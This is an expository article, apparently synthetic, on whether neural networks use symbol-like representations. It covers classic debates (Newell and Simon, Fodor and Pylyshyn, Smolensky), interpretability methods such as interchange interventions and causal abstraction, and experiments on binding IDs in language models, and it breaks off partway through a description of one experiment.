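# Symbolic Concepts in Understanding and Supervising Learned AI Representations

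## What symbols and learned representations are

Most modern AI systems are artificial neural networks, programs that compute with long lists of numbers and learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People describe, instruct and regulate these systems in words. Researchers working on symbolic concepts in AI study whether a capable network needs something like words or logical symbols to compute, and whether people can label what happens inside it with words and rely on those labels.

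A person looking at a photograph of a bird may write, "it has a red wing." A vision transformer, a common type of network for images, divides the photograph into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. Such a list is an **activation**, meaning the numbers a network produces at one layer and position while it processes an input. Researchers who want to know what a vision model has learned, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), have to start from these lists. A reader can change one part of the sentence ("it has a red beak", "it has a black wing"), and someone who has never seen the bird can deny the sentence or use it in a rule. An activation has no obvious parts to change in this way. It may well encode the redness of the wing, but mixed with the light, the pose and the branch behind the bird, and none of its numbers are labeled.

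### Symbols, names and patterns

A **symbol**, in the strict sense, is a discrete token that combines with other tokens by rules that depend on its form and not on what it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) listed eight conditions for a symbol system, drawn from the classical theory of computation. The tokens are arbitrary marks, manipulated by explicit rules that are themselves written in tokens and depend only on the marks' shapes. Simple tokens combine into composite strings, and the whole system can be systematically interpreted. Harnad insisted on all eight conditions because almost anything can be described as following a rule. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "furnace on below 70 degrees", but it does not follow that rule in his sense, because the rule is not written anywhere inside it. He argued that the neural networks of his day were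 not symbol systems either, since their connections did not decompose and recombine according to any syntax. Whether that is still true of trained networks has to be tested by experiment.

*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) defends a looser definition, drawing on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol means something to someone by agreement. A flag, for example, represents a country because people agree that it does, not because of the cotton it is made from. On this view anything can serve as a symbol, including a continuous vector, and a system's use of symbols is judged by how it behaves with other users of them. This definition includes the symbol's user, whom Harnad's conditions leave out. But it deliberately specifies no mechanism, so it is little help in understanding how a network computes, and the strict definition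 is better for that purpose.

A **named concept** is a category or property that people have a word or phrase for, such as "red wing" or "being tested". A **learned representation** is the numerical encoding of its input that a network acquires in training. Learned representations need not correspond to named concepts, and *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic explanation of why. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing unit. In a **distributed representation**, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Distributed representations generalise without an added mechanism. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections of every unit in the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the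 network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. The drawback is that a distributed pattern has no obvious part to label with a concept's name, as a single unit would be in a local representation.

Hinton and colleagues also thought it more fruitful to see distributed representations as one way of implementing symbolic schemes, and warned against treating the two as rivals. A representation can therefore be both distributed and symbolic, so finding that a network spreads its information over thousands of numbers does not by itself show whether it manipulates anything like symbols.

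### From tokens to activations and back

Language models today are mostly transformers, and a transformer begins and ends with discrete symbols. It produces text in four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and a table supplies a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. This is the embedding.
2. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, in a language model only from earlier ones. A feed-forward network then works on each position by itself.
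3. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. This is the unembedding, and a higher score means a more probable next token.
4. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The **residual stream** is the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic developed this view of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If *h*ₙ is the vector at one position after layer *n*, then *h*ₙ = *h*ₙ₋₁ + *a*ₙ + *f*ₙ, where *a*ₙ is what the attention heads add and *f*ₙ is what the feed-forward network adds. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the strong claim that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. Anything one layer passes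 to a later one, including a concept, must be encoded as numbers in this stream.

The language model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the states after each layer total about 131,000 numbers for every token of text. A reader can't interpret these numbers one by one, because a single coordinate need not have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole space of the residual stream were rotated, and the matrices that interact with it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Information sits in directions and subspaces, which are combinations of coordinates, and persists there until some layer removes it.

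### Three things that "symbolic" can mean

"Symbolic" can refer to a system's written notation, its explicit variables and rules, or its use of categories that people have words for. In early AI one word was enough because these occurred together. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed English sentences. Its code had explicit variables and rules for blocks and their places, and its users had words for its categories, such as "red" and "block". A trained network can have one of these features without the others, and many arguments about "symbolic" AI are between people who mean different ones.

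Notation outside the network, such as text, computer code and logical formulas, is the easiest kind of symbol to find. A system can process notation with very little internal computation. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and then unembeds it to predict the next. It cannot move information between positions, so at best it approximates a table of which token tends to follow which, predicting "Obama" after "Barack", for example. The model has no layer in which to compute a variable, and it can make these predictions without any category of presidents or surnames.

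A variable-like code is a part of the network's internal state that can take different values and that later processing depends on. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found one in small recurrent networks, which carry a single running state from token to token. The network sees between 1 and 20 tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The researchers transplanted part of the running state from one sequence into another and checked whether the network continued as if the number had changed. They found a count that goes up as the tokens arrive and down as the network responds, with zero marking the end. They call it "symbol-like" because it was graded, more like a quantity on a scale than a digit. The example is not perfectly clean, since the inputs are tokens and people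 already have the word "count" for what was found, but the network's data contained neither numerals nor that word. Small transformers solved the same task without a running count by recomputing the total from the earlier tokens at every step, so correct answers alone are not evidence of such a variable.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) provides an example of named categories. It used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a vision model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then compared the features with CUB, a collection of bird photographs annotated with each bird's attributes. One feature was most active on gulls and gull-like birds, and another followed a head or throat attribute that birds of different classes share. The names for these features came from the annotations, although their values are computed from the image.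 A detector that is active for gulls is also not yet a variable that a program could set to "gull" or "heron" and compute with. Harnad called the output of a detector that reliably tells horses from everything else a "categorical representation" and counted it as nonsymbolic, since in his theory the symbol is the name that someone or something attaches to it.

### Symbols for people and symbols for the machine

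A symbol has a **computational role** when the system's own processing depends on it, and an **interface role** when it lets people understand, instruct or check the system. SHRDLU's "red" had both roles. The count in the recurrent networks had only a computational role until Grant and colleagues found it. A caption that a separate program writes to explain a network's decision has only an interface role.

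The distinction follows Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They note that calls for "neuro-symbolic" AI, which joins neural networks to symbolic components, mix two motives. Some researchers want symbols as a common language between people and machines. Others want them as abstractions the machine produces for its own reasoning, in the tradition of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who placed symbols at the root of intelligent action. Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether machines need symbols of their own, but argue that people need the common language either way.

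Without shared symbols, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, which Kambhampati and colleagues call a poor way for humans to design their own future, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded trajectories. Exchanging raw data is possible, and AI developers train systems by asking people which of two recorded behaviours they prefer, but in complex tasks it puts an intolerable cognitive load on the human. For example, a person can tell a household robot in one sentence never to carry a full cup over a laptop. To convey the same rule by comparing clips, they would need enough clips to exclude every other reading, such as a dislike of cups or of desks. Kambhampati and colleagues grant that clips suit skills that people cannot put into words, though they note that even basketball players have coined names for their moves. They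 want a symbolic interface in addition to the other channels, and their group has built systems for explanation and advice along these lines.

This position paper does not measure cognitive load. Its suggestion that the same load led humans to evolve language is a guess, qualified with "perhaps". The main conclusion does not depend on that guess, because laws, safety rules and job instructions are already in words, and whoever checks a machine against them needs some account of the machine in the same words.

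The argument cannot show that such an account will be available. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect a learning system's own abstractions to line up with human ones. They compare the case with Wittgenstein's lion, which people would not understand even if it could talk. So even if a machine contains symbols, people may not be able to use them. The researchers' design allows for this by having the agent decide entirely by its internal models while the interface builds a parallel account in human terms. The machine can therefore perform just as well when the account is wrong, so good performance is no evidence that the account is right. Kambhampati and colleagues wonder whether deciding and explaining might one day merge, much as philosophers have argued that language, which people developed to talk to each other, came to shape how they think.

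### What ties a name to a thing

A common language also needs **grounding**, the link that ties a symbol to the things or internal states it stands for. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of the word "chair", which lets people talk about chairs when none are in the room but does not by itself supply what a chair is. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every look-up leads to more characters, so the learner never reaches their meanings. His remedy was to attach the elementary names to detectors that learn from the senses to pick out things such as horses and chairs, and he thought neural networks were good candidates for the detectors.

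Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that this change alone does not solve the grounding problem, because the vectors of a model trained on text reflect only how tokens occur with other tokens. The paper distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding and focuses on reference, the link between a representation and something in the world. Connecting words to images does not establish reference, because the encoding of an image is another representation that needs its own link to the world. The paper still argues that some language models, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, have the right causal history for their states to refer to things in the world.

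Supervision depends on a link between "red wing" as the supervisor uses the phrase and some state of the network. Kambhampati and colleagues propose learning that link from positive and negative examples, with the aim of matching how the user would apply the phrase. Labels from crowd workers are mostly enough for everyday words, but specialised fields need their own examples. They warn that any grounding learned this way will be "noisy at best".

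### Present, used and rightly named

Anyone who reports a concept inside a network can therefore be asked whether the concept is present, whether the network uses it, and whether its name means what a person takes it to mean.

A concept is present in a network's activations if they carry information about it, for example if they differ systematically between birds with red wings and birds without. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, adds that the format of the information matters. The signal leaving the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple decoder could extract it only after much further processing. Researchers therefore often test whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the concept. This test is stricter than presence alone, and it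 assumes something about what the rest of the network can use.

Baker and colleagues also stress that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format without affecting what the system does. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes as predicted. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), the tested models' representations met several criteria for being concepts but failed the ones about causality.

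Philosophers often add the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this condition alongside information and use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that almost implements a simple circuit, and finds it natural to say that the network misrepresents two different inputs when it treats them as the same and outputs the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Whichever definition is better, a supervisor needs to know when a reading is wrong.

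A representation can carry information that the model uses and still be given the wrong name. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright strip beside a dark one. Judging by correlation alone, such a cell could equally represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. Similarly, suppose that most of the red-winged birds in a training set stand among reeds, and that a researcher finds a direction in the activations that predicts "red wing" and changes the model's answer when altered. The direction may still track the reeds rather than the wings. To find out, the researcher would have to show the model red wings against a bare sky, and reeds with no bird in them.

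## Arguments over whether capable systems need symbols

Long before anyone could test a trained network for symbols, philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about whether an intelligent system must contain them. Their arguments start from different facts: the success of early AI programs, the way human thoughts are related to one another, the conventions that give a flag or a word its meaning, and the falling cost of computation. Each argument implies something about what a researcher should find inside a network.

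### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The boldest claim for symbols comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs and received the 1975 Turing Award. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols and can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can interpret these expressions by carrying out the processes, as a computer runs a stored program. Any symbol may designate anything, and the system can hold a practically unlimited number of expressions. Newell and Simon pointed out that this definition nearly describes an ordinary general-purpose computer.

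Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and knew of no way to prove it by logic alone, so the premises of their argument are observations:

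1. Programs built as symbol systems act intelligently in a steadily widening range of tasks, from puzzles and chess to understanding speech.
2. Symbol-manipulating programs also model how people solve problems, form concepts and remember.
3. Nobody has a rival account specific enough to test. Behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, the candidates of the time, had not shown how their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.
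4. So symbol systems are probably both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence.

The claim that the hypothesis has no rivals has aged worst. A trained neural network is as specific as any program, and networks now do most of the tasks on Newell and Simon's list. A defender could answer that these networks run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. But if the zeros and ones in a computer's memory count as symbols, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can be digitised. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, remark that nobody would then doubt sufficiency except "a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis concerns the architecture of the intelligent system itself and goes beyond the familiar point that a universal machine can carry out any computation.

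For a network, then, the hypothesis has to be about the network's own states. The designation condition is easy to satisfy. The count that Grant and colleagues found in their recurrent networks would satisfy it, because the count depends on the number of tokens and affects the network's behaviour. It is much harder to show that a network can build new expressions without limit, or that it has expressions for its own processes and can execute them.

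### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, research on neural networks went by the name of connectionism, and its supporters hoped to explain the mind with it. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that they could not. Their argument is about human and animal minds, and it runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. (In the original, John loves "the girl".) Thought is systematic in this way throughout.
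2. This needs explaining, because a mind might have had either ability without the other.
3. If both thoughts are built from the same parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged, then the two abilities come together. If each thought is a single unit without parts, there is no reason why they should.
4. No other explanation is on offer.
5. So thoughts are structured symbols, and the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents things.

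Fodor and Pylyshyn compare someone who knows English with someone who has memorised a huge phrase book. The second person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this kind of gap. Animals probably don't either, since it would be odd to find one that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

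Fodor and Pylyshyn also describe two toy machines that infer "A" from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes "P". The other is a network with a node labeled "A and B" and a node labeled "A", joined so that activity in the first excites the second. The expression on the tape contains the token "A" as a part, but the node labeled "A and B" does not, and the network would run the same if someone swapped its labels. They call a system Classical only if its symbols have parts and the arrangement of those parts causes what the system does next, so giving a node a readable label does not make a network Classical.

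They allow that a network could implement a Classical system, much as transistors do. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they have no alternative to the Classical theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies only partly to AI. Evolution or upbringing may have made every human mind systematic, but an engineer can build a capable system that is not, so researchers have to measure whether a given model is systematic. If it is, the argument gives some reason to expect reusable parts inside it. The strength of that reason depends on whether Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that nothing else could explain systematicity.

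### Roles and fillers in a single vector

Paul Smolensky took up the challenge of representing structure in a network without giving each part its own place. Networks of the time usually dedicated a pool of units to each position in a string, so the pools worked like registers in a computer and a longer string simply did not fit. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, described a scheme in which every unit can take part in representing every constituent. It treats a structure as a set of roles with a filler in each, gives every role and every filler a vector, combines each filler with its role by an operation called the tensor product, and adds up the results:

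*s* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to see how it works. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1). (The verb would need a role of its own, and two dimensions have no room for it.) Simply adding John and Mary gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so a plain sum loses the difference between the two thoughts. The tensor product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other:

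- John ⊗ lover = (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Mary ⊗ loved = (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)
- "John loves Mary" is the sum, (4, −2, 3, 1)

Exchanging the fillers gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts now differ. We can find the lover in the first thought by taking its numbers in pairs, (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplying each pair by the lover vector, adding, and dividing by 2, the vector's squared length. The results are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which form (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the vector for the loved one give (3, 1), the vector for Mary. This "unbinding" works for any filler, including one that has never occurred in that role, so the scheme treats the two thoughts alike.

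Recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow only two such roles. Suppose Ann, (−1, 0), joins as a witness and the witness role is (1, 0), which is half of lover plus half of loved. The total becomes (3, −2, 3, 1). The lover comes out as (0.5, 2) and the loved one as (2.5, 1), still recognisably John and Mary. The witness comes out as (3, 3), which is nearer to Mary than to Ann. Smolensky counts this gradual blurring as an advantage over registers, which hold everything perfectly until they are full and then hold nothing more. With thousands of units for roles, the blurring would begin much later.

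Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on whether they required a representation to contain its symbols as parts. None of the four numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) belongs to John, so the vector does not contain John as a part the way the tape contains "A". Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, wrote that the work began as a response to their attack, and he refused to treat it as an implementation of symbolic AI. He thought a network that merely implemented symbolic rules would be faster and more tolerant of faults than symbolic AI but just as brittle. He wanted processing to satisfy many soft constraints at once, which step-by-step symbol manipulation could only approximate.

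Philosophers continued to disagree. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, interpreted Smolensky's vectors as encoding Classical trees and held that his solution to the systematicity problem still did not work. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended the solution as an account of systematicity that needs no Classical architecture. Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991), thought that the systematicity argument fails but that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's.

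The arithmetic shows that a vector with no separable parts can encode who loves whom, and that a simple fixed operation can read it out again, so a network does not need a separate place for each symbol. It doesn't show that trained networks use such a code. Smolensky describes an algorithm by which a network can learn good role vectors, but that network is already built to bind fillers to roles by tensor products, and an ordinary network need not learn the same arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds are always systematic, and showing that networks can be systematic does not answer that question.

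### Symbol use as a matter of degree

Santoro and colleagues reject the assumption, which the other writers discussed here share, that the question is about internal codes. They define symbols by convention, so they treat symbol use as something a system does more or less well, and they judge it by behaviour. They ask how readily a system learns existing conventions, whether it invents new ones when they would help, whether it understands how one symbol's meaning affects others, whether it changes meanings on purpose, and whether it can explain why its reasoning steps make sense. They judged that the language models of 2021 were good at learning conventions but showed little sign of inventing any in pursuit of a goal. Their questions still apply, though that assessment is out of date.

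If this is right, systematicity is weaker evidence for symbols than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Santoro and colleagues cite experiments in which adults, asked to combine familiar elements in new ways, got only 70 to 90 percent right even in fairly simple domains. People may owe what systematicity they have partly to their surroundings and education. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered a similar complaint about sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which are grammatical but almost impossible to follow. They attributed such failures to limits of memory and attention and held that the underlying ability is sound. The same reply could be made here, but it would fit almost any error rate unless someone shows that the errors shrink when people get more time or a pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention such evidence for language.

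A supervisor who wants to predict how a system will fail in unfamiliar conditions needs to know its mechanism as well as its behaviour. In the counting experiment, the recurrent networks and transformers did the same task by different mechanisms.

### Sun's argument from compression

Jun Sun, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, comes close to reversing Newell and Simon. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, published in July of that year, asks why intelligent systems need explicit symbolic reasoning at all. His answer has these steps:

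1. Every computational model simplifies reality and leaves information out.
2. Explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for the information left out. Sun calls these two claims together the Compression Principle.
3. So the more a model preserves, the less explicit symbolic reasoning it needs. This is the Modeling–Reasoning Trade-off.
4. Machines can now build very rich models, while human memory and attention have hardly changed.
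5. So symbols will matter less inside machines and more at the boundary between machines and people.

His running example is a busy junction. A human driver can't track every vehicle, pedestrian and patch of ice, so a traffic light reduces the scene to red, yellow or green. If all the cars drove themselves, exchanged information and predicted each other's paths, each could use its own model to work out whether it was safe to go, without the light. Pedestrians would still need the light because they cannot inspect what hundreds of cars are computing, and a city council cannot write laws about the cars' activations. In the terms used here, the light would lose its computational role but keep its interface role. Sun adds that machines will keep using symbols wherever these give a computational advantage, so he predicts a shift of emphasis rather than the disappearance of symbols from computation.

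The argument is weakest in its claim that reasoning "compensates" for a simplified representation. Sun writes that reasoning "reconstructs information that is useful for decision making but absent from" that representation. But he also writes that no amount of reasoning can reconstruct information that was never represented. The second statement is certainly true. If a model *m* gives two situations *x* and *y* the same description, so that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*), then any inference *f* from that description must give the same answer for both, so *f*(*m*(*x*)) = *f*(*m*(*y*)). For example, a driver who knows only that the light is green cannot deduce that a van is about to run the red light on the cross street.

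"Compensates" must therefore mean something weaker. It could mean that the reasoner adds knowledge from elsewhere, such as that vans rarely run red lights, in which case that knowledge fills the gap and inference only applies it. Or it could mean that reasoning makes explicit what the model only implies, which fits Sun's remark that reasoning derives conclusions "not explicitly represented". But then the model was not missing any information, and a richer model would not necessarily reduce the amount of reasoning needed.

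Reasoning also supplies computation, which a problem can require even when all the relevant facts are given. Sun's trade-off leaves this out (the objection is the present author's own). In Sudoku, the printed grid and the rules determine the solution completely, so no further fact about the world would help, yet a solver has to work through many steps. Likewise, a full description of a chess position, together with the rules, settles whether White can force a win, but players still have to search. Newell and Simon observed that there are generators of legal moves but no generators of winning ones. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play.

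The objection shows that some problems take many steps, but a network might carry out those steps in its activations without anything that should be called a symbol. The objection is therefore not enough to defend Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are necessary.

Sun's best reply would be that a learned model can do the computation in advance and store the results. Newell and Simon themselves provide evidence for this. Chess masters recognise on the order of 50,000 patterns on the board, and each pattern suggests what to do, so strong players search far fewer lines than a program without such knowledge. A network trained on millions of games could learn something similar, and it would seem to an onlooker to play without reasoning.

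The reply works for positions that resemble the ones in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismiss storing every answer as a trick that becomes impractical once a task is large, so the reply depends on how far the stored patterns generalise. Where the patterns no longer apply, Newell and Simon expect the system to enter "terra incognita" and face long searches again. Stored results reduce the reasoning needed for familiar problems, but much of the reasoning people want from AI is about unfamiliar ones, such as new research problems, unusual legal cases and Sudokus designed to be awkward. Language models also do better when they write out intermediate steps, which suggests that stored patterns don't remove the need for step-by-step reasoning.

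The traffic light is also an odd example of compression, though this objection is again the author's own. A light on a fixed timer contains no information about the traffic. It works because everyone agrees to stop at red, which settles who goes first. Two self-driving cars that reach a junction at the same moment can each have a perfect model of the other and still need a rule for giving way. They might settle it with a message, which would be a symbol that machines use among themselves.

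Sun's conclusion about people is better supported than his account of machines because it does not depend on the trade-off. It rests only on the premise that people cannot fully follow a large network's computation but must still instruct and check it. Kambhampati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from that premise five years earlier.

### What each view predicts inside a network

Newell and Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Smolensky wrote before transformers existed, so the predictions below extend their arguments to systems they did not discuss.

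| Position | What a capable trained network should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | Lasting states that refer to things, combine without practical limit and can name operations for the network to carry out | A generally capable network whose own states, once understood, do none of this |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn | The same parts in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", with later processing that depends on their arrangement | Reliably systematic behaviour with no reusable parts behind it |
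| Smolensky | Fillers and roles added together in one vector, a simple operation that recovers each filler, and gradual blurring as structures grow | Separate registers with a sharp limit, or bindings that no such operation can recover |
| Santoro and colleagues | No particular code; different mechanisms behind similar skill | One kind of code in every fluent symbol user and in nothing else |
| Sun | Less explicit symbolic reasoning as models grow richer, with symbols mostly where people meet the system | Richer models that depend more heavily on explicit steps for the same tasks |

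Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction is hard to tell apart from Smolensky's by watching what a model does, because both imply that it will handle "Mary loves John" correctly. A researcher could instead intervene on a model that has read "John loves Mary", replacing the pattern for John as the lover with the pattern for Mary as the lover, and see whether the model now answers as if Mary were the lover. Success would show that the model uses a reusable binding between a person and a role. To find out whether that binding is a separate token or one term in a sum, the researcher would also need to test whether other bindings share the same numbers and begin to interfere as more people enter the story.

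## Symbol-like variables inside trained networks

The experiment suggested for "John loves Mary" is an **interchange intervention**, the usual way to test whether a network computes with a particular variable. A researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input for which the suspected variable would have a different value. They then rerun the base input, replace the activation thought to hold the variable with the one from the source run partway through, and let the network finish. If they are right, the output will be what the base input would give if only that variable had changed.

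*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The network receives two pairs of pictures and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Suppose the base input is two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, so the right answer is "no". In the source input, the faces match. If researchers copy the activation that holds the result for the faces from the source run into the base run, the answer should switch to "yes", although the faces in the base input still differ.

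An algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of a network if some translation between them preserves the effects of all such changes. Let *i* be a change to the network, let ω(*i*) be the matching change to the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Then:

τ(network run with *i*) = algorithm run with ω(*i*)

In other words, researchers get the same result whether they change the network and translate the outcome, or translate the change and run the algorithm. In a network built by hand for the picture task, two units compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative results set to zero. The units are equal exactly when the two inputs match, so the translation is easy. In a trained network, researchers found no group of units that held a variable this way, but they found the algorithm after rotating the activation space.

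The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of tested input pairs for which the altered network and the altered algorithm agree. A high score supports the proposed match on those pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that the score also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A supervisor would want to know whether a score of 90 percent came from scattered errors or from complete failure on one kind of input.

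### When the translation does the work

A more serious objection is that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if nothing restricts the translation, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their fairly mild assumptions are that the network is large enough, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still lead to every output. If an activation still determines the whole input, a flexible translation can calculate any variable from it. The translation can also turn a changed value back into some activation that produces the desired output, so an algorithm can fit even when the translation carries it out instead of the network.

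Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible translation, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear translation, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space, accuracy approached 100 percent only once the model was fully trained. The flexible translation failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on.

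This suggests two safeguards, simple translations and tests on new inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because success with a non-linear map shows less. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps can also miss real structure, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a plainly non-linear way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a network implements an algorithm even when only a convoluted translation connects them. It adds that the algorithm explains little unless it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs.

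The experiments on language models below largely avoid the problem because the researchers did not train a translation. They copied activations unchanged, or added and subtracted averages, and neither operation is flexible enough to solve the task by itself.

### Tags that hold a pair together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, came close to performing the John and Mary experiment. They gave a model the information that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does so with **binding IDs**, vectors that work like matching luggage tags:

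- activation at a name = vector for the name + name tag *k*
- activation at a country = vector for the country + country tag *k*

Alice and France both get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand both get tag 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

If this is right, swapping only the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt obtained the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 by averaging activations over many texts, which cancelled out the particular countries. They added this difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from that for Thailand. Accuracy in Meta's LLaMA-30B fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the tags on the names, the two swaps cancelled and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length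 had almost no effect.

The tags are also partly independent of the subject matter. In texts with three pairs, the model scored 88 percent on the capitals task with that task's own tags and 71 percent with tags taken from a task about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 33 percent. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, although one question-answering format relied on another mechanism.

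In the earlier arithmetic on Smolensky's scheme, simply adding the vectors for John and Mary lost the information about who loves whom. Adding a tag works here because a transformer keeps a separate activation for every token, so John and Mary don't have to share one vector and the tag only has to mark which tokens belong together.

Tags can still interfere with each other. They lie in a continuous space, and most mixtures of two tags also work as tags. But when Feng and Steinhardt placed two tags close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing between two people. This suggests that models would have trouble with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found such trouble in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

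Their experiment is a neat use of interchange. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activation at the last token of the source text into the run on the original. The answer then depends on what that activation encodes:

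- "jam" if it encodes a place in the list, since Ann comes second in the source text
- "ale" if it encodes the name in the question, since Ann loves ale in the original
- "pie" if it points directly to the answer
- "tea" if it encodes nothing relevant

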